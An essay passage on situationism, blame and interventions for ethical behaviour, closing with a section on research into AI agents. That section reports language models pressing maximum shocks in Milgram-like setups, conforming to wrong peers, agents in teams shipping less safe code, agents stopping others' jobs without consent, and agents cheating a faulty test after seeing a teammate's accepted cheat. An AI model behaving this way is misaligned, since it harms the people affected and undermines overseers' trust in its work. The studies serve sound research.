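Some of the evidence that Harman and Doris used is now weaker, including the Stanford prison experiment, which is no longer good evidence that a role alone makes decent men cruel. To explain why the guards behaved so differently from one another, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in a 2007 review for The New Republic that people have different thresholds for harming others. On a shift of three, one guard might start humiliating prisoners unprompted, a second might join in after seeing one man do it, and the third might join after seeing two. If the first guard had also needed an example to follow, nobody would have started. A small difference in one man's character could therefore decide how a whole shift behaves.

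The dime study has had replication problems, and its result was suspiciously strong. The correlation between finding a dime and helping was about .85, nearly twice the correlation between height and weight. Other research has found, however, that people in a good mood help more.

Alfano thinks the findings most damaging to virtue ethics were those in which people responded to things that were not reasons, such as smells or subtle cues about warmth. When researchers repeated the studies, many of these effects were weak or absent. Larger studies do find that situations strongly predict behaviour, but the predictive features, such as having a job to do or a chance to deceive someone, give people reasons to act, even if those reasons are sometimes bad.

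The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006), which Doris co-wrote, replies that the case against character never depended on a few studies. That is fair, since it is well established that circumstances affect how people behave. But the case also depended on the circumstances being trivial. Harman and Doris, writing with Maria Merritt, were struck by how "insubstantial" the influences were, but an authority standing beside you is a substantial influence.

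Milgram's results have held up better than the dime study's, but some of his participants may have continued the shocks because they believed the learner was safe or the research was worth his pain. Either belief makes their conduct more understandable, but it doesn't show that they were compassionate. A compassionate person who was unsure whether the screams were real would have insisted on finding out first, but obedient participants often read the next question while the learner was still protesting.

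The experiments are therefore good evidence that most people's decency depends heavily on who is with them and what others expect. They are much weaker evidence that trivial things sway people, and no evidence that character does not exist.

### Explaining and excusing

The experimenter's instruction helped cause Prozi to press the 210-volt switch, but that doesn't settle whether Prozi was to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causation from blame with the case of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion. If he had no reason to expect the explosion, he caused it but may not be blameworthy. His ignorance might excuse him, but the mere fact that his act had causes cannot, because every act has causes, including Brandt's refusal. If having causes removed blame, it would also remove credit from the people who refused.

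On one widely held view, people are responsible for a wrong if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. They must have been able to recognise and respond to the reasons against the act, and their circumstances must have left them a reasonable way out. Prozi kept stating the reasons, so he recognised them, and he had a way out because he could have refused outright.

It is less clear whether he was able to respond to those reasons. Dana Nelkin argues in *Freedom, responsibility and the challenge of situationism* that this is the real worry for responsibility, whatever we decide about character traits. The experiments make us wonder how often people use the abilities that make them responsible.

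A common answer is to consider what the person would have done in slightly different circumstances. Prozi might well have stopped if two other "teachers" had refused, which suggests that he was able to act on the learner's pleas. Carolina Sartorio, in *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, finds a problem with this defence. One difficulty is that people may be able to do something in one setting but not in another, just as someone who swims well in a pool may drown in the sea. Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, concludes that the threat is real but that philosophers can largely meet it if they give up some familiar assumptions. The assumption that looks hardest to keep is that people have the same ability to respond to reasons in every situation.

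Milgram's participants are not excused just because most of them failed. Fifteen of the 40 who heard the learner's protests refused to finish, so refusing was possible for many ordinary people. Fiddling expenses is still theft even if most people in an office do it. But a high failure rate is evidence that doing right was difficult, and difficulty is a reason to blame people less.

How much a situation excuses someone depends on the case. A Rwandan farmer whom a militia would have killed for refusing had a strong excuse. Prozi had a weaker one, because he faced only an insistent experimenter. The Hamburg policemen who shot Jews at Józefów after Major Trapp had offered to let the older men step out had very little excuse, though stepping out meant losing face with their comrades. The late students who did not notice that the man in the doorway needed help may have a different kind of excuse,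 if their failure to notice was not careless.

A situational explanation can also show that more people are responsible. Prozi was to blame for pressing the switch, and if the shocks had been real, the experimenter who told him to continue would have been to blame as well.

### Moral luck

Even someone who had a fair opportunity may have been unlucky to be in a situation where they needed it. Thomas Nagel discussed this problem in his 1979 essay *Moral Luck*. We normally think that people deserve blame only for what they can control, yet we blame them for things that depend heavily on chance. Of two equally careless drivers, we blame the one who kills a child more than the one who gets home safely. Chance also affects the circumstances people face. Nagel's example is a man who became an officer in a concentration camp but might have led a quiet, harmless life if the Nazis had never come to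 power.

Milgram's results allow a rough estimate of the effect of this kind of luck. Assuming the 40 people who chose the shock level themselves were otherwise like those in the voice-feedback condition, about 24 more of them would have gone to 450 volts if they had volunteered when that condition was being run, and they left without learning this.

Harman discusses a similar comparison between citizens of Nazi Germany, who did not resist the persecution of the Jews, and citizens of England, who might have behaved the same way in their place. He considers judging people's actions but not their characters. This solves much of the problem, because it is reasonable to blame those who gave the last shock for a wrong that the others did not commit, but we have no evidence that they were worse people.

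It doesn't remove luck altogether, because those who gave the last shock are still responsible for something that the others avoided by chance. Nagel thought that, in a sense, the problem has no solution. Luck also affects praise. Gretchen Brandt grew up in Hitler's Germany, and when Milgram's team asked whether her background had influenced her, she said, "Perhaps we have seen too much pain."

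## What makes people more reliably ethical?

If most people's decency depends heavily on who is with them and what others expect, an organisation can improve behaviour by choosing different people, changing how they think, or changing the situations, groups and rules they work in. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, but few studies measured real wrongdoing. Most relied on what people said they had done, or on how much they cheated for small sums in an experiment.

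### Choosing better people

Questionnaires can identify more honest people, but only roughly. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earn money in a sorting task and then report their income. The researchers took 35 per cent of the reported income as a tax for the Red Cross, so anyone who reported less kept more. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty and humility paid more of what they owed, but the rank correlation was only .14. In Funder and Ozer's illustration of a correlation about this size, around 60 of 100 high scorers would do well, compared with 40 of 100 low scorers. A company screening job applicants this way would probably do worse, because applicants, unlike these participants, have a reason to fake their answers.

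Past behavior is a better guide. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that American financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. Some of this may be due to their employers, since misconduct was much more common at some firms than at others. A clean record is also weak evidence about someone who has never faced much temptation, and most of Milgram's participants presumably had clean records.

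### Teaching people to step in

In 1978 Arthur Beaman and colleagues tested whether people who know about the bystander effect are more likely to help. According to InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, they put 80 psychology students into four groups of 20. One group watched a film about Latané and Darley's work, one heard a lecture on it, one heard a lecture on obesity, and one did nothing. Two weeks later, each student came for a supposedly unrelated study and found a man lying on the floor. A confederate of the researchers was with the student and ignored the man. In the first two groups, 42.5 per cent of students helped, compared with 25 per cent in the other two.

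Of the 40 students who had learned why bystanders fail to help, 17 helped, compared with 10 of the 40 who had not. More than half of the taught students still did not help. If the teaching had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Schools and universities run programmes that teach students to step in when someone is at risk of sexual assault. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) combined 27 studies, 21 of them randomised and nearly all American. One to four months after training, trained students reported intervening more often than untrained students, by 0.27 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.36). The average trained student reported intervening more than about 61 per cent of untrained students. After six months to a year,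 the gap was 0.12 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant, though only four studies followed students for that long.

These programmes run outside the laboratory, but the evidence about them comes from questionnaires, with items such as whether the student had walked a drunk friend home. Trained students know which answer the trainers hope for. The course also taught them to look out for such occasions, so they may remember them better.

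The programmes did not clearly reduce assaults. Four studies asked students six months to a year later about sexual coercion they had committed. The difference in favour of training was 0.10, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30, so training could have slightly increased coercion or reduced it by a worthwhile amount. A later review, *Who Is Considered a Potential Victim, Perpetrator, or Bystander* (Kettrey, Thompson and colleagues), also found no significant effect of men's programmes on perpetration. Nason (2026) notes in *A Power, Gender, and Network Conscious Review of College Student Bystander Behaviors* that some studies suggest training unintentionally shifts harm from majority students to minority students.

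Bystander training grew out of Latané and Darley's five steps, so it is a good test of whether their theory is useful. Trained students intervened more, but the effects on the earlier steps were mixed, with little or no effect on noticing an assault, for example. Kettrey and Marx (2020), in *Effects of bystander sexual assault prevention programs on promoting intervention skills*, concluded that the link between the skills taught and the rise in intervening is uncertain. The programmes may work simply by showing students that their classmates would approve of intervening.

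### Oaths and plans

Reminders of the Ten Commandments and signatures at the top of a form failed to make people more honest, but explicit promises have done somewhat better. Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths in the tax game, and ten of them raised compliance significantly. Without an oath, people paid 82.3 per cent of the tax they owed on average, and with the best oath they paid 89.7 per cent. The share of people who under-reported fell from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent.

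The most effective oath was a plain promise to report the income from this particular task honestly. Telling people that misreporting was forbidden worked almost as well (89.4 per cent compliance). Oaths that appealed to self-image or trust did much less. Compliance was 84.7 per cent when people declared "I am an honest person", and 82.7 per cent, hardly different from no oath at all, when they promised honesty to earn their fellow citizens' trust. If people cheat only as far as they can still feel honest, declaring "I am an honest person" should have been among the most effective oaths.

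The effects are small. Taken together, the oaths raised compliance by 0.09 standard deviations. The best of the 21 probably came first partly by chance, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated its effect at 0.17. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a separate set of experiments, found an average effect of 0.13, but in one of them the oath increased cheating. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty*, a truth-telling oath reduced lying from 56 to 41 per cent, but the evidence for the overall drop was weak (p = .07, even on a one-sided test).

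Outside the laboratory, honesty oaths have had mixed or null results against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud. This may be because the most effective laboratory oaths worked by making the rule clear. Someone playing a tax game may think bluffing is part of it until he has to promise not to, whereas real taxpayers already know they are supposed to tell the truth.

If-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, are meant to help people do what they already want to do. A person decides in advance how he will respond if a particular situation arises, instead of just resolving to be brave. Prozi could have planned that if the learner asked to be let out, he would stand up and leave. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, writes that such plans help against both pressure from other people and tiredness.

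The estimated average benefit of if-then plans shrank as the evidence grew. An early synthesis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations. A 2024 synthesis of 642 tests, described in The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, found 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour, and one correction for publication bias reduced the overall figure to 0.15. Plans worked better for people who strongly wanted to reach the goal, so they might have helped Prozi, who wanted to stop, but not Batta, who didn't seem to.

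The test closest to ordinary wrongdoing took place in schools. In a pilot survey of 321 pupils who had witnessed bullying, half had seen hurtful teasing, and about two thirds of those had reacted passively. Mauduy, Bagneux and Sénémeaud (2023), in *Fostering victim-defending behaviors among school bullying witnesses*, then randomly divided 101 pupils into three groups. One group made if-then plans, another went through "induced hypocrisy", in which people endorse a standard and then recall times when they broke it, and the third was a control. Three months later, the first two groups both reported defending victims more than the control group did, and the hypocrisy group reported the larger increase. Pupils who have admitted to hypocrisy have an extra reason to say they have improved, so the result needs to be tested with reports from teachers or classmates on how the pupils behaved.

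### Designing the situation

Milgram's variations suggest four ways to make harmful orders easier to refuse. Only some of them have support from outside the laboratory.

| Change | Went to 450 volts in Milgram's experiments | Evidence outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Allies who refuse | 4 of 40 with two defiant peers, 25 of 40 without | Indirect, from nurses who could consult colleagues |
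| A visible victim | 16 of 40 in the same room, 25 of 40 next door | No comparable test |
| A right to stop, stated in advance | 16 of 40, against 25 of 40, which may be chance | Historical cases only |
| Personal accountability | 37 of 40 when someone else pressed the switch | Strong for tax, weak for violence |

The evidence about allies comes from two hospital studies. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study with an overdose of Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it. Because the second study changed both the drug and the nurses' access to colleagues, we can't tell how much of the difference came from talking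 to colleagues. Its advantage is that the participants were real nurses who thought they had real patients.

Giving people the right to stop does little if stopping means letting others down. Most of Burger's participants were willing to continue even though they knew they could leave and keep their money, and few of the policemen at Józefów accepted Trapp's offer to step out. More would probably have accepted if they had not had to step forward in front of their comrades. Letting people decline in private would be easy to arrange and is worth testing.

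Accountability has the best field evidence, though that evidence concerns money. In 2011 the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues analysed a Danish experiment in which the tax authority audited thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers or banks had also reported, but substantial on self-reported income. Letters threatening an audit also made people declare more of such income. People with self-reported income differ from salaried employees in other ways, but lying is plainly less attractive when the tax office can check against a bank's records. Such checks make people behave better without making them more honest.

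### Using group loyalty

Reicher and Haslam think people do harm out of loyalty to a cause. If they are right, a better cause should make people behave better. *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with police officers in Ghana. Randomly chosen officers received training that encouraged them to see themselves as "Agents of Change" and to recover their original motives for joining. Twenty months later, the trained officers reported better attitudes towards citizens and cheated less in a game for money.

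This is among the most promising results in the field, because the effect lasted so long and the officers do a job in which corruption matters. But the researchers ran the game themselves, so an officer who remembered the course might have guessed what they hoped to see. Cheating in a game is also only a stand-in for taking bribes at a roadblock.

A sense of belonging does not always improve behaviour. WBCSD's *Your Code of Conduct May Be Sending the Wrong Message* (2020) summarises research in which codes of conduct that used "we" seemed to increase misconduct. Perhaps employees expect a company that sounds like a family to be more forgiving. The Ghanaian training gave officers a shared purpose that they would betray by being dishonest, whereas using "we" only conveys that employees belong.

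### Codes, training and protection

Most large companies have a written policy against bribery. In *Is Less More*, Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025) tested whether such policies work by randomly assigning 1,235 employees of an international technology company to different treatments, including a traditional 19-page policy in legal language. No type of policy improved knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt choices in a bribery game. Employees' decisions depended instead on what they thought was normal in the company. This fits Gächter and Schulz's explanation of why students lie more in some countries, and suggests that a policy nobody appears to follow is close to useless.

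More demanding instruction may work better than the document Köbis's employees had to read. American investment advisers must study for a qualifying exam on which their careers depend, and in 2010 that exam reduced its coverage of rules and ethics. In *Can ethics be taught*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. Unlike nearly all the other studies, this one measured misconduct at work, but nobody randomly assigned the exams, so other differences between earlier and later recruits may explain part of the gap.

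According to Juta CompliNews, the exam made the most difference to people with no record of misconduct and little or none to those who already had one. Training therefore seems to work best on people who need it less urgently, and selection seems more useful for known offenders.

Whistleblowers need protection because they often suffer for reporting wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower claimed to have been dismissed, forced out or given different duties as a result. Money also encouraged reporting. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

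In 2010 Congress introduced rewards and stronger protection for people who report securities fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) found that accounting fraud then became less likely at companies newly exposed to such a law, relative to companies already covered by similar state laws. Because Congress introduced both measures together, the study cannot show whether stronger protection alone would have been enough.

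### The cost of more refusals

Making people more defiant would not always make them more ethical, although it looks that way in Milgram's best-known variations, which all involve bad orders. In a less famous condition, the learner insisted on continuing but the experimenter told the participant to stop, and all 20 participants stopped. The same deference that led others to give shocks of up to 450 volts protected the learner here.

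In ordinary life most orders are harmless or useful, and a measure that makes people refuse more often can do damage even if it works. Suppose a share b of orders are wrong, that obeying a wrong order costs H, and that refusing a good one costs C. A measure that raises refusals of wrong orders by x and of good orders by y is worthwhile if

b × x × H > (1 − b) × y × C.

Suppose one order in 100 is wrong, and obeying it does 20 times as much harm as refusing a good one. Training people to refuse wrong orders then does more good than harm only if it raises refusals of wrong orders by about five times as many percentage points as refusals of good ones. If it raised refusals of wrong orders by 30 points, it would do more harm than good if it also raised refusals of good orders by more than about 6. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a general habit of suspicion is a poor goal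 in a hospital or a fire brigade. Where wrong orders are catastrophic, as in an army, a much higher rate of mistaken refusals may be acceptable.

Caspar's experiments illustrate the trade-off, because they included orders to give a shock and orders not to. More Belgian civilians than officer cadets refused nearly every order to give a shock, but the only people who usually gave one when told not to were also civilians.

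If-then plans carry a similar risk. *More than planned* (Bieleke et al., 2018) found that a plan also affects behaviour in situations that resemble the planned one, and makes people perform worse if those situations need a different response. *Self-regulation in ultimatum bargaining* (Kirk et al., 2011) studied a game in which one player offers a split of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players who wanted to stay calm and had an if-then plan for doing so accepted more unfair offers. That earned them more money, but someone who has trained himself to stay calm may also put up with treatment he ought to resist.

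The best measures therefore help people tell good orders from bad ones. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug and could ask a colleague, so they could check a doubtful order and had no reason to distrust sound ones. Milgram's defiant peers might also have helped people judge orders, or they might have made people refuse any order. Nobody can tell which, because Milgram never had two peers refuse a reasonable instruction.

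### Avoiding the test

Suppose a colleague you have long flirted with invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Drawing on situationism, Doris advises you to turn down the invitation rather than rely on your character to keep you faithful over the wine, because refusing is easier earlier in the day.

This is good advice when people can see the danger coming. Juta CompliNews reports that advisers with more ethics training were more likely to leave Wells Fargo during its scandal over fake accounts. But Milgram's volunteers thought they had signed up for a study of memory, and a Rwandan farmer could not choose to be somewhere else. As a policy for whole institutions, the advice may backfire. If scrupulous people avoid the jobs with the strongest temptations, less scrupulous people will fill them, much as the advertisement for a study of prison life attracted more aggressive men. Avoiding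 temptation also takes good character, because someone has to be wise enough to turn down the dinner before the temptation arises.

Changing people's surroundings has produced the largest effects, but those effects may last only as long as the surroundings do. Zimbardo argues in In-Mind's *From Heavens to Hells to Heroes* that people can resist powerful situations if they learn to recognise the pressure, and calls those who refuse more "street wise". He offers no test of this, and results from Beaman's students suggest that awareness helps only some people. People do, however, take training with them into situations nobody planned. Niemi, Machery and Doris suggest in Scientific American that people can deliberately cultivate care and fairness, values associated with greater sensitivity to victims' suffering. Their evidence is correlational, so it is unclear whether deliberately acquiring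 these values would change someone's behaviour.

Research on situations and groups has led to interventions with some success, notably bystander training and the police course in Ghana. The theory that people cheat only as far as their self-image allows helped to inspire honesty oaths, which work a little in experiments, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. Brain research has not yet produced a comparable intervention. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reviews bodily responses that accompany if-then plans, but psychologists developed the plans before looking for these responses.

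## Do the findings carry over to artificial agents?

Many companies now give work to AI agents. An agent is a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, with tools for actions such as running code or placing orders. Agents take instructions from people and often work in teams, so they face some of the same pressures as Milgram's participants and Darley and Latané's bystanders. Researchers have tested language models in versions of those experiments and, more recently, in office tasks that involve a similar conflict. Below, words such as "refuse" and "cheat" describe what a model does, whether or not it feels anything.

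### Milgram's procedure

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had a language model act out Milgram's experiment. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 real participants. This shows the model could imitate Milgram's participants, but not that it would obey an order itself.

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave language models the role of the teacher. Scripts supplied the experimenter's and learner's lines, and there were 12 buttons instead of Milgram's 30 switches. They tested 11 models that anyone can download, 30 times in each of eight versions of the experiment. The models pressed the last button in 800 of the 2,640 runs. In the version closest to Milgram's, they did so in 65 of 330 runs, or about 20 per cent.

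Few of the models are close to that average. Three of them account for 63 of the 65 runs that reached the last button. LFM2 reached it in 28 of its 30 runs, while Kimi K2.5 never reached it in any version. Gemma 3n reached it in half of its 30 runs. The model and the starting instructions were the same each time, so the difference between those runs must come from chance in how the model picks its words. Milgram tested each person only once, so some of the variation he found between people may also have been chance.

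Models often generated text expressing distress but kept pressing, much as Prozi did, though Pihlakas and Dagohoy have not yet counted how often. They suspect a simpler cause than obedience, which is that language models continue patterns. After nine presses in a row, the most likely continuation may be a tenth. They propose testing this by hiding the earlier presses from the model.

Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* describes a study by Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and his colleagues. They ran 80 sessions with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a Kimi model, and the agent gave the 450-volt shock in 79 per cent of them. Afterwards, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral. Ben-Zion concludes that the models knew they were doing wrong, which would make this close to ordinary wrongdoing. But the ratings only show that a model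 can apply a moral rule when asked, not that the rule influenced its choice to give the shock.

Language models were almost certainly trained on accounts of Milgram's work, which is a problem for both studies. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials of seven classic psychological experiments. Some effects appeared only when the researchers named the experiment, and one never appeared. Adding a single sentence about the model's persona could erase or reverse an effect. A model that recognises Milgram's experiment may imitate the participants described in its training data, or refuse because those accounts present the experiment as a warning against obedience. These obedience rates are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do at work. Tasks that don't resemble a famous experiment provide better evidence.

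### Agreeing with the group

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after several confederates had all given the same wrong answer. The participants often gave that answer too, even though they could see it was wrong.

Language models also conform to others' wrong answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 models that several others had agreed on a wrong answer. The models abandoned 22.8 per cent of their correct answers to multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, and 71 per cent when they had to recall a fact without choices. They conformed less in subjects where they were more accurate (r = −.92 across 57 subjects), and a model's size made no difference. Models seem to conform mainly when they can't check the answer themselves.

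Most remedies made the models less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. The strongest earlier method raised the share of correct answers they kept against a wrong group by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected when the group was right by 15.3 points. If abandoning a right answer is as bad as keeping a wrong one, the method is worthwhile only if a model that is right meets wrong peers about twice as often (15.3/7.9 ≈ 1.9) as a model that is wrong meets right ones. Training people to refuse orders involves the same trade-off. The exception among the remedies for models was asking the model to reason through the question first, which improved both figures in subjects where the models could work out the answer.

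Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six leading models to fill in a missing word, first alone and then after seeing other participants' answers. If a model sometimes chose a word when alone, it chose that word 49 percentage points more often after seeing ten others choose it. It hardly ever followed the others when they chose a word with a very different meaning. The researchers doubt that models experience anything like social pressure. Their results fit the idea that a model uses other answers as information, mostly when it is undecided.

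Information may not be the whole explanation. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), two simulated peers who backed a wrong answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems from 100 to 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not give way at all. In one setting, the written reasoning was sound 68 per cent of the time but the final answer was right only 23 per cent of the time, so the model often worked out the answer and then gave a different one. Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but conformity is a better name because the peers had already given an answer, as Asch's confederates had.

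### Teams that do worse than one agent

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested diffusion of responsibility more directly. They asked either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach the target would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

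Every model built a less safe program as a team than alone. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it once they noticed. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average difference between a lone agent and a team fell from 24 to 4 points. That fits diffusion of responsibility but doesn't prove it. The behaviours were judged from the transcripts by an AI model that knew how each run had turned out, which could have made the link look stronger. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

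The failure is worse than the one Darley and Latané found. In their seizure study, the victim was about as likely to get help eventually whether one person or five were listening. A team of agents did worse than a single agent. The cause may also be different. The students had no separate jobs, but each programming agent had its own part of the program and tended to stay within it. Agents learn to follow instructions closely, which is usually good.

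Group chats, having agents review each other's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, helped more. This resembles the advice to point at one person in a crowd and ask him to call an ambulance. The most reliable remedy also had the manager write a safety document.

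Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. The agents had to share a limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The larger teams had different tasks, so size may not be the only reason.

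Most of this is poor coordination rather than wrongdoing. But GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Groups usually scored higher in sessions where this happened, so judging agents only by group results would reward the interference.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a clearer kind of rule-breaking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly.

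Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the team's record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

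Seeing a cheat may both teach an agent how to cheat and suggest that cheating is allowed, and both effects seem to matter. Agents saw the same cheating code whether or not the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance, but copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when it did. Employees in the bribery game likewise followed what they thought was normal rather than the written policy.

Honest teammates also reduced cheating, as defiant peers reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not show whether the cheat was accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

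Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models that Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 of its sessions where the record showed an accepted cheat.

### Matching the levels

| Level of explanation in people | Nearest equivalent in an agent | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
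| Brain processes | Activity inside the model | Good for research, because researchers can record and change it |
| Thinking | The reasoning the model writes before it acts | Partial, because the text may leave out the real cause |
| The immediate situation | Instructions, tools and automatic checks | Close |
| Group membership | Other agents | Close for influence, unproven for loyalty |
| Culture | Training data and the organisation using the agent | Loose |

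Researchers can examine a model's inner workings much more easily than a brain's. In a small model, Vaid built a detector for the internal activity that appears when the instructions permit cheating. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for one with explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the effect of the label itself is uncertain. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in which changing a model's internal representation of "desperation" affected whether it cheated. Woodward recommends this kind of intervention as a test, and the brain studies of obedience have nothing comparable.

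A model's written reasoning is better evidence than Milgram's interviews in one respect, because the model produces it before it acts. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose suppliers under an environmental rule that excluded the cheapest ones. In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, the model's reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. In those cases the model had not overlooked the rule, but we can't tell whether it accepted the rule in the sense that ordinary wrongdoing requires, and its reasoning may not reveal why it broke the rule.

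The same experiment shows that agents can respond to a situation much as people do. When the rule was a plain command with no penalty, most models followed it every time. When the instructions mentioned a small and unlikely fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent. Tenbrunsel and Messick's factory managers also complied less when they faced a small fine. But five of the 12 models stayed at 100 per cent, so the effect does not hold for all agents.

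Agents respond to other agents' status and roles as well as their answers. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton) reports that agents in a lower position were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli et al.), some models playing guards and prisoners behaved antisocially even when they weren't given an unpleasant personality. The guard's persona made a large difference, as officers' training did in Sydney. None of these studies measured whether an agent identified with a group, so we can't tell from them whether engaged followership applies to agents.

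Culture is the weakest match because it covers both a society's norms and an organisation's. Training data may carry a society's norms into a model, but Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would follow the rule. The organisation using the agent is easier to study. It writes the instructions and decides what counts as acceptable work, as the experimenters did at Stanford.

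A model's lasting tendencies seem no easier to infer from one test than a person's. Models did differ in Okamoto's study, with average compliance ranging from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. But Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and lone agent in the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, in the news task. A developer who tested it only on the news task would have had little warning of the gap in the sepsis task.

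### What should "obedience" mean?

Robbins argues that Milgram's tapes should change what we mean by an obedient agent. The people Milgram called obedient broke more of the experiment's other rules than those who quit, so Robbins asks whether they were aligned with the experiment they had agreed to or with the experimenter in the room. Each time they skipped a step and he didn't object, they learned a little more about what he wanted, until they gave that more weight than their written instructions. Similarly, an AI system may start by following a user's careful instructions and end by giving him whatever he will accept when he is tired.

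Vaid's experiments support this. The written rule forbade cheating but the automatic check accepted it, and most agents followed the check. More obedience to the written rule would have prevented the cheating. Robbins goes too far, though, in suggesting that current systems cannot point out such a conflict, since Claude Opus 5.5 did so every time.

Faithfully following the original instructions is also not enough to make an agent good. A participant who followed every step of Milgram's procedure, up to 450 volts, would have been completely aligned with the experiment, but a good agent would have taken the learner's side when he asked to be let out.

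### Imitation and copying

One objection to these comparisons is that agents may behave like people without sharing their motives. For example, an agent may conform without fearing embarrassment. A patient whose sepsis the program misses is harmed either way, but the motive matters when choosing a remedy. Letting people decline an order in private may make refusing easier for them, but there is no reason to expect the same of agents. Naming one responsible person should work for both, because it depends only on everyone knowing whose job it is.

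Unlike people, agents can also be copied, and companies can run many copies of the same one. The calculation that a seizure victim with five listeners would get help 84 per cent of the time assumed that the listeners decided independently. If they were five copies of a model that always made the same decision, the figure would be only 31 per cent, the rate for a single listener in that group. Real copies vary somewhat, as Gemma's runs did, so their figure would lie in between. An organisation that relies on many copies to catch each other's mistakes therefore gets less protection than it would from the same number of independent agents.

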